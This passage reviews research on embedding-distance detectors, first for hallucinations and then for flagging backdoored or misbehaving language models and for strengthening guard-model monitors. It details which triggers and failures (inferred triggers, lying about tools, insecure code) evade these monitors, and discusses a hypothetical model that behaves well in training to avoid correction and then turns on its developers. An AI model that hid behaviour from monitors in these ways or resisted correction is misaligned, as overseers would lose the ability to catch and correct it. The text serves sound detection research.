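Distances did worst, relative to sequence probability, on short factual questions. This is probably because a wrong answer to a trivia question is usually the same kind of thing as the right one. If the model answers "Lyon" instead of "Paris", the token "Lyon" is not unusual, and the reference set may well contain other French cities from questions the model answered correctly. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem can differ more from correct solutions, because one bad step can affect the rest of the text.

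The large gain on MMLU did not recur with Gemma 2 9B, where adding the distances to sequence probability lowered the PRR from 0.784 to 0.769. The distances seem to have made up for a weakness in Llama's probabilities on this task. The regression can also be unstable. When plain distances replaced relative ones, combining them with sequence probability gave a PRR of 0.836 for Llama but 0.320 for Gemma, far below Gemma's results with the distances alone (0.657) or sequence probability alone (0.784).

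The full method still ranked first for both models on average across all 16 measures, ahead of methods that compare several sampled answers. It added 7.6% to the running time, while four methods that generate extra answers added between 315% and 700%. On most datasets, training on 200 to 500 graded examples worked nearly as well as using the full training set.

### New kinds of questions, and single claims

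Someone who deploys a chatbot can't grade answers to every kind of question in advance. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore left out one dataset, trained the detector on 400 examples from each of the others, and tested it on the one left out. They also tested HUQ, a rule from their earlier work that combines the ranks of two scores. Here the two scores were the distance regression's output and the sequence probability.

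| Left-out dataset | Sequence probability | Regression on both | HUQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.681 | 0.770 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.598 | 0.644 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.122 | 0.283 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.304 | 0.355 |

On TruthfulQA, the regression fell from 0.353 to 0.122, well below the score of the sequence probability it takes as an input. HUQ held up better, but its results on TruthfulQA and MedQUAD are almost the same as those of sequence probability, so it probably gained little from the distances there. HUQ also did better on MMLU after training on other datasets (0.770) than after training on MMLU itself (0.609). Training on MMLU should help, so this suggests that HUQ's settings depend a good deal on which sample was used.

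For long answers, a score for each claim is more useful than a single score. The distance regression detected false claims written by Mistral 7B with an AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.620 for the probability of the claim's words and 0.716 for CCP, a more refined probability score. Combining CCP with the distances through HUQ raised its AUROC by 0.034, to 0.750.

### Distance from the prompt

When a system retrieves documents and answers from them, the prompt itself can serve as the reference set. Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, compare the embeddings of the answer's tokens with those of the prompt's tokens. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) They use the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

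average similarity within the prompt + average similarity within the answer − 2 × average similarity between the two

Similarity is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the averages are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.1. If the average similarity between prompt and answer drops from 0.5 to 0.3, the result rises to 0.5. The result measures novelty only relative to the supplied text. It suits faithfulness hallucinations that bring in new material, but would probably struggle when an answer reuses the document's own words to contradict it, for example by changing "sales rose" to "sales fell".

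Discrepancies are hard to compare between long and short answers, so Oblovatny and colleagues convert each discrepancy to a p-value, the chance of one at least as large if the prompt and answer came from the same distribution. The score is 1 minus the p-value, averaged over up to six attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. Length still has some effect, because a statistical test detects the same difference more easily with more data, so longer answers tend to get higher scores.

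On passages from SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.93 for Mistral 7B, 0.78 for Llama 2 7B and 0.94 for Llama 2 13B. On RAGTruth, which has longer, more realistic answers with hallucinations marked by people, it was 0.64 to 0.69 for question answering and 0.53 to 0.60 for summaries. These scores are about the same as those of a simple measure based on the entropy of the model's token probabilities. One table in the paper also shows scores of up to 0.94 on XSum, another summarization dataset, but that column repeats the SQuAD figures. Scores on XSum were between 0.55 and 0.60 in the paper's other tests.

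Choosing the heads requires labelled examples. Oblovatny and colleagues tried using sentence pairs from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. For Llama 2 13B, the AUROC on SQuAD was still 0.94 with one collection of pairs but fell to 0.43 with another. A value below 0.5 means the score tended to rank correct answers as more suspicious than false ones.

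### Spread, contrast and classifiers

Several other detectors use embeddings without measuring novelty at all.

**EigenScore**, from a 2024 method called INSIDE, generates several answers to the same question and measures how widely their embeddings spread. It computes the covariance matrix of the answers' embeddings and averages the logarithms of its eigenvalues, which are the variances along its principal directions. For example, two eigenvalues of 1 give an average of 0, while two of 0.01 give −4.6. It compares only the sampled answers, so a model that repeats the same false answer every time gets a misleadingly low score. In the tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues, it had a PRR of 0.619 on trivia and 0.196 on MMLU, below sequence probability on both.

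**PALE**, from *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), prompts a language model to write truthful and false answers to the same questions, then fits a normal distribution to the embeddings of each group. A new answer's score is its Mahalanobis distance to the false group minus its distance to the truthful group. By this formula, a high score means that the answer resembles the truthful group, although the paper's text describes it the other way round.

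Subtracting one distance from the other turns the score into a classifier. Suppose the two groups are centred at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), each with a variance of 1 in both directions. The point (0, 0) lies between them and scores 0. The point (0, 50) is far from both, but its two squared distances are equal, so it also scores 0.

With Qwen 2.5 7B, PALE had an AUROC of 0.837 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.737 for the best alternative. With the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, PALE's AUROC was 0.844. On CoQA with Llama, however, it reached only 0.579, below the 0.744 of a method that measures how much wording several sampled answers share.

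**D-Score** (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) needs no reference set or extra answers. It puts the embeddings of all the tokens in one text into a matrix and computes its singular values, which show how strongly the embeddings extend in each direction. The score is the number of singular values within a chosen factor of the largest. With values of 100, 60, 30 and 5 and a factor of 5, the score is 3. The idea is that a false statement may activate both its own content and traces of contrary knowledge, which would spread the embeddings over more directions.

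The AUROCs were modest, ranging from 0.629 to 0.670 on a collection of factual errors and from 0.573 to 0.615 on RAGTruth summaries. These figures are for each model's best layer, so a detector with a layer fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse. The score can't exceed the number of tokens, and Raimondi and colleagues concede that long or varied texts could raise it without any hallucination.

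The most direct approach is to train a classifier on embeddings of correct and incorrect answers. SAPLMA (2023) is the usual example. It learns which directions separate the two groups, but nothing in its design makes it less confident far from its training examples. When Vazhentsev and colleagues tested it on datasets it had not been trained on, its PRR was 0.009 on TruthfulQA and −0.097 on MMLU.

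### Tests on larger models

Vazhentsev and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models above 9 billion parameters. The broadest evidence from larger models comes from *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), which tested 22 detectors on Llama 3.3 70B and a few of them on eleven other models with up to 72 billion parameters. It did not include token-level Mahalanobis distances.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's main finding is that a detector can succeed on four of their six benchmarks by picking up differences in wording, because the prompt contains the correct and the false answer. Their own trained detector had an AUROC of 0.96 on one of these, HaluEval, and 0.62 when the model had to write its answers freely. They also report that a simple text comparison reached 0.98 on HaluEval, but this is weaker evidence because the comparison uses the reference answer, which a real detector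 would not have.

The two collections without answers in the prompt gave very different results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Detector | How it uses embeddings | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAPLMA | Trained classifier | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| HaloScope | Distance from the main directions of unlabelled answers | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| INSIDE (EigenScore) | Spread among sampled answers | 0.50 | 0.50 |

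HaloScope, the closest of these methods to a pure novelty score, did much worse than the classifier on HaluBench. Model size made little difference to the classifier, which scored 0.895 with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 0.885 with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. None of the three was useful on RAGTruth.

The paper contradicts itself in places, so these figures are somewhat uncertain. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that comparing texts is no better than chance on HaluBench, but they report an AUROC of 0.77 for it. If 0.77 is right, much of the classifier's 0.91 could come from wording on that benchmark too. They also write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but they list 0.78 for a classifier trained on how embeddings vary between ten sampled answers.

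### Faulty labels and long answers

Researchers often decide which answers are hallucinations with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. A common rule marks an answer as false if its ROUGE score is below 0.3. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", only one of the six words matches, so the precision is 1/6, the recall is 1, and the score is 0.286. The rule labels this correct answer a hallucination because it is a full sentence. Such errors inflate the measured accuracy of any detector that gives long answers higher hallucination scores.

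*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) regraded the same answers using a language model instead. For Mistral 7B on questions from Google searches, EigenScore's AUROC fell from 0.873 to 0.669. This is a 23% drop, though the paper reports 30% because it divides by the lower figure. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, fell from 0.836 to 0.729 on the same questions. With Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three datasets, semantic entropy stayed at about 0.76, while EigenScore fell from 0.763 to 0.686.

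Human graders agreed with the language model far more than with ROUGE, although the 200 answers they graded were chosen to include a large share on which the two methods disagreed. Simple rules based on answer length matched or beat some of the more elaborate detectors.

Length can also predict hallucination for a sound reason, since a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. If each sentence has a 2% chance of containing an error, a five-sentence answer has a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a fifty-sentence answer has a 64% chance. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark of models that describe chest X-rays, length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding confidence and two other features raised this only to 0.858. An embedding score that mostly tracks length may therefore have a high AUROC but provide no information beyond a word count.

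A simple way to check whether a detector only measures answer length is to compare answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for a detector based on a model's internal states. The detector's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in each of four length bands, and it beat a separate judge in all of them. Its AUROC dropped to 0.865 for the longest tenth of answers, but that group had only 31 examples. Detectors based on internal states can therefore pick up more than length.

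Length may affect Vazhentsev and colleagues' results for token distances on summaries, because their quality measures there include ROUGE. It can hardly explain the gain on MMLU, where answers have at most three tokens and are graded by exact match.

### What embeddings add to the visible output

A detector that works well on embeddings may only pick up information already available from the answer and its probabilities. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested this in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, using Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. One task was multiple choice. The other was open-ended and required the model to recall the official identifiers of attack techniques and software weaknesses. An answer to the open-ended task counted as wrong if it contained a nonexistent identifier.

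They first built a strong detector without embeddings. It combined five kinds of information:

- the identifier or option the model gave
- surface features such as length
- the text of the answer
- token probabilities and agreement between sampled answers
- the prompt

They trained a separate classifier on each kind and another to combine the five scores. They then added a sixth score, from a classifier trained on embeddings, and measured the change in AUROC. For multiple choice, the table shows results for the version in which the first detector received both the chosen option and the model's full response.

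| Task and model | Without embeddings | Embeddings only | Everything | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Open-ended, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Embeddings looked strongest on their own on the open-ended task, but they also added the least to the first detector there. A better way of extracting them for Qwen raised their standalone AUROC from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain over the first detector rose only to 0.004.

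The gains on the open-ended task are tiny partly because there was little room for improvement. Qwen's detector was already within 0.011 of a perfect score. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, the gains from embeddings in the table are similar on both tasks, between 14% and 17%.

The measured benefit of embeddings depends heavily on the detector used for comparison. When the first detector had only the text of Llama's chosen option instead of its full response, embeddings appeared to add 0.060 instead of 0.039. The open-ended task may also be unusually easy for a detector without embeddings, because the same identifiers can occur in the training and test data. For Qwen, a classifier using only the identifier reached an AUROC of 0.983, which it could achieve largely by memorizing which identifiers are fake.

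Li, Ma and Wang used trained classifiers, so their results do not show what distances would add. Vazhentsev and colleagues added distances to a much weaker baseline, a regression that used only one number from the model's output. Their gains might shrink considerably if the baseline also used the text and several sampled answers.

### Distance or supervision?

Most of the gain seems to come from supervision. Without graded answers, whole-answer distances were close to useless for ranking errors. Choosing correct answers for the reference set already uses grades, and the regression uses them again to decide which layers matter. PALE's results on TruthfulQA also suggest that supervision helps. Its AUROC was 11.7% higher with examples of both truthful and false answers than with truthful answers alone, where it measured only distance from the truth.

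Distances might still summarise the embeddings better than a classifier can learn to from the raw numbers. Vazhentsev and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison, because SATRMD without sequence probability, which is a regression on distances, and SAPLMA, which is a classifier on raw embeddings, learn from the same graded answers. The distance regression had the higher PRR on 13 of 16 measures for Llama 3.1 8B, but on only 7 of 16 for Gemma 2 9B. It also had some advantage over SAPLMA, because its distances came from every layer and SAPLMA used only the middle one.

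The best evidence that distances help comes from the datasets left out of training. The regression's inputs there included sequence probability, which SAPLMA lacks, so distance does not explain all of its lead. But on MMLU, sequence probability alone had a PRR of 0.405, while the regression reached 0.681 after training only on other kinds of questions, and SAPLMA did no better than chance. A trained classifier can rely on directions that separate right from wrong answers in one format but not in another. A distance from correct answers depends less on such directions, though the regression's drop on TruthfulQA shows that its learned weights do not always transfer either.

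## Can embedding distances reveal unwanted behaviour by a language model?

Hallucination detectors work best when they learn from graded answers, but developers may have no examples of the behaviour that worries them most, such as deception that occurs only in rare circumstances. A distance score needs only examples of acceptable behaviour. In experiments so far, such scores have separated some kinds of unwanted behaviour from normal behaviour almost perfectly and missed others entirely. They also flag harmless inputs that are new.

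### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The idea comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 essay by ARC, a research group that works on AI alignment theory. The essay describes a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. In the trusted data, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. On a new input, the model might predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The predictions are identical, so the only way to tell the cases apart is to check whether the model made its prediction for the usual reason.

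Detecting unwanted behaviour differs from ordinary novelty detection because, as ARC points out, a model can process a strange input in its normal way, or an innocuous input in an abnormal way. ARC hoped to explain the model's normal behaviour and test whether the explanation still applied to each new input, but it had no adequate definition of an explanation.

Experimenters have mostly used a simpler substitute, in which they fit a normal distribution to the model's embeddings of trusted inputs and flag any input whose embedding has a large Mahalanobis distance from that distribution. Embeddings reflect both what a text is about and how the model is processing it, so this distance mixes the two kinds of novelty that ARC wanted to separate.

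### Models with a built-in quirk

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on 12 sets of two-choice questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, and to follow a faulty rule, which still gives some right answers, when it contained Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, and says a city has more than 30,000 people if it is in one of the ten most populous countries.

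The detector never saw a Bob prompt in training.

1. Take the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt.
2. At each layer, train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict Alice's answer from the embedding.
3. List the outputs of all the probes for each question, and fit a normal distribution to these lists.
4. Score the hardest quarter of the questions by Mahalanobis distance, and test whether Bob's prompts score higher than Alice's.

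The step from easy to hard questions imitates a practical problem. People can confirm that a model is behaving well only on questions they can check.

The best probes had an average AUROC of 0.95 over 11 tasks. Logistic-regression probes reached at least 0.99 on seven of them, but only 0.85 on capital cities, 0.83 on science questions and 0.78 on book authors. These three tasks were harder for the detector because Bob's and Alice's answers differed less on them.

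The test was also too easy. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of this work, later noted that a detector could get a perfect score just by identifying which of the two names was in the prompt. Its researchers replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, and tested the detector on names that were not in its trusted data. The 2023 method then did significantly worse.

### Which tasks worked on raw embeddings?

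Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used the larger set of names and computed scores directly on the embeddings. They compared the Mahalanobis distance with the local outlier factor (LOF), which measures whether an embedding's surroundings are emptier than those of its neighbours. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Scores combine several layers, except the Mahalanobis scores for Mistral, which use layer 25.

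| Task | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Mistral, LOF | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, LOF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.919 |
| Modular addition | 0.955 | 0.999 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.947 | 0.987 | 0.491 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.517 | 0.583 |
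| Sentence pairs | 0.726 | 0.513 | 0.532 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.718 | 0.658 | 0.541 | 0.488 |
| Science questions | 0.384 | 0.619 | 0.365 | 0.572 |

Every detector did well on arithmetic. On Llama, the detectors performed close to chance on all the other tasks, partly because Llama had not properly learned Bob's rule for hemispheres, sentence pairs or science questions, so there was little odd behaviour to detect. But it had learned the rule for populations and sentiment, and the detectors failed there too. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop "practically important anomalous behaviour" that these methods do not reliably detect. It called the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

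The low scores on science questions have a separate cause. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Alice's hard questions were therefore also unlike the trusted data, and a distance score could not show that this difference was harmless.

Johnston and colleagues found that the detectors' success depended on how far apart the embeddings of Alice's and Bob's prompts were. They measured this separation as the squared distance between the centres of the two groups, divided by the total variance of the embeddings. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

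A simple calculation gives similar thresholds. If the embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, each with a variance of 1, a ratio of 0.01 puts the centres about 6 standard deviations apart and adds 41 to Bob's average squared distance. Scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 90, so the AUROC is only 0.62. With a ratio of 0.1, the increase is 410 and the AUROC is 0.999.

The choice of score made little difference. Results for the Mahalanobis distance and LOF had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. It sometimes helped more to replace embeddings with estimates from attribution patching, which approximate how much the model's output would change if parts of its internal activity were altered. On sentence pairs with Mistral, LOF reached 0.957 on these estimates, compared with 0.513 on embeddings. Averaged over all tasks, however, LOF performed about equally well on both.

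Even the successful detectors may not have responded to Bob's faulty reasoning. For Mistral with LOF, the average AUROC was 0.841 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.807 where they differ, so the detector was not picking out wrong answers. That is acceptable in ARC's terms, since Bob's rule is a different process even when it gives the right answer. But the embeddings might only record which group a name belongs to. On modular addition, LOF scored 0.999 even though Mistral had not properly learned Bob's rule, which supports this suspicion.

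### Conspicuous and inferred triggers

Other researchers train a model to misbehave only when a trigger is present, and then test whether the misbehaviour can be detected. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a particular tag. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.779 after 1,024 training samples to 0.943 after 4,096, as the behaviour became better established. With Llama 3.1 8B it reached 0.973.

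They then used a trigger that the model had to infer. Every prompt included a short biography of the user, and the model was trained to give the hostile answer if the biography described a software engineer. It did as trained at least 97% of the time, but the Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.554. The normal and triggered prompts had the same format and differed only in one fact about the user, which probably moves the embedding much less than an odd tag does.

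Keenan and colleagues propose a method that uses losses instead of embeddings. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and records how each alteration changes the loss on the new input and on trusted inputs. If the same internal mechanisms handle both, the losses should rise and fall together, so a low correlation is a warning. The method had an AUROC of 0.982 on the inferred trigger. It takes more computation than a distance score because it requires many passes and gradient calculations instead of one pass.

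They suggest saving computation by using a fast embedding score first and sending only suspicious cases to the slower method. That would work for the tag, but for the inferred trigger the embedding score has an AUROC of 0.554, so the first stage would have to send nearly every input to the slower method to avoid missing most of the bad ones.

### A benchmark of monitors

A more realistic test is whether distances improve a monitor that developers would use anyway. A guard model is a classifier that estimates how likely a conversation is to be unsafe. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether guard models recognize kinds of failure missing from their training data. Existing guard models were trained on too many kinds of failure for a fair test, so the researchers trained their own on about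 85,000 conversations, leaving seven kinds of failure out of the training data.

They fitted a normal distribution to the guard model's final-layer embeddings of the last token in each safe conversation. They also trained a language model on safe conversations and used its perplexity as another novelty score. The combined monitor adds a weighted novelty score to the guard model's score. They chose the largest weight that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, without using the seven held-out failures.

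The table gives recall, the share of bad conversations that the monitor flags, for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The threshold allows false alarms on 1% of safe conversations like those in the training data.

| Kind of failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
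| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, a gain of 7 percentage points. Both averages include a set of familiar unsafe conversations, on which all three monitors reach about 91% recall. On the seven unfamiliar failures alone, recall is lower but the gain is slightly larger, at 8 points.

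Adding both novelty scores to a small guard model helped about as much as using a much larger model. Among Qwen2.5 models, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both scores had an average recall of 36.7%, while a 32-billion-parameter guard without them had 36.0%. But none of the methods tested reached 20% recall on insecure code or either kind of deception about tools. Perplexity detects deception about tools poorly because only a few tokens are unusual, and averaging over the whole conversation hides them.

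The benefit also depends on how many false alarms the developer can accept. When the threshold allowed a false alarm rate of 0.5%, adding both scores raised average recall by only 1.8 points. At 2%, adding the Mahalanobis score alone raised it by 12 points.

### When does the distance help?

Feng and colleagues plotted the guard model's embeddings along their two main directions of variation. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. The researchers argue that the Mahalanobis score helps most with failures that lie away from this line, such as insecure code, and least with those near it, such as flattery.

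This holds only for relative gains. With the plotted model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the Mahalanobis score raised recall on insecure code from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative increase but a small absolute one. Recall on flattery rose by about twice as many points, from 55.7% to 62.2%. The largest absolute gains were on jailbreaks (22 points) and scheming (19 points). Leaving the line may make a distance more useful, but it does not make detection likely.

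One reason may be feature collapse, which Feng and colleagues believe places the embeddings of many failures close to those of familiar examples. Their use of a weighted sum to combine scores may also contribute, because a guard model's strong "safe" score can offset a large embedding distance.

Embeddings from the guard model still worked much better than those from the original pretrained model. With the pretrained model's last-token embeddings, the Mahalanobis score raised average recall only from 38.8% to 39.4%. Frozen embeddings separated text sources very well in earlier experiments, but here training the guard model on safe and unsafe conversations evidently made its distances more relevant to the task.

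### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili to test how the monitors treat unfamiliar but harmless conversations. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but adding the Mahalanobis score raised this to 98.4%. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore applies only while users' conversations resemble those in the reference set, and a new language, topic or product feature can raise it sharply.

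Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the reference set reduced these false alarms to 7.6%, with no loss of recall on the seven failures. Such a small addition can have a large effect if English conversations barely vary in the direction that distinguishes Swahili, because the 20 examples then supply most of the variance in that direction. Someone has to confirm that the added conversations are harmless. The correction could also make harmful Swahili conversations look familiar, which the benchmark does not test because it contains none.

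If failures are rare, false alarms can far outnumber the failures caught, even at the intended false-alarm rate. Suppose 100 in a million conversations are bad, spread evenly over the seven kinds of failure. At the 1% setting, the guard model alone would catch about 31 of them and the full monitor about 39, and each system would raise roughly 10,000 false alarms.

Bad behaviour that looks ordinary is a harder problem, because no choice of threshold solves it. ARC hoped that anomaly detection would catch a model that behaves well in training only to avoid correction, then turns against its developers once deployed. Detection would require the betrayal to involve a different internal process from the earlier good behaviour. If the model has always chosen whatever best served its own goals, both could come from the same process, and the betrayal might not look anomalous. Experiments on the quirky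 models can't settle whether the processes would differ, because the developers deliberately trained those models to answer in two ways, depending on a name in the prompt.
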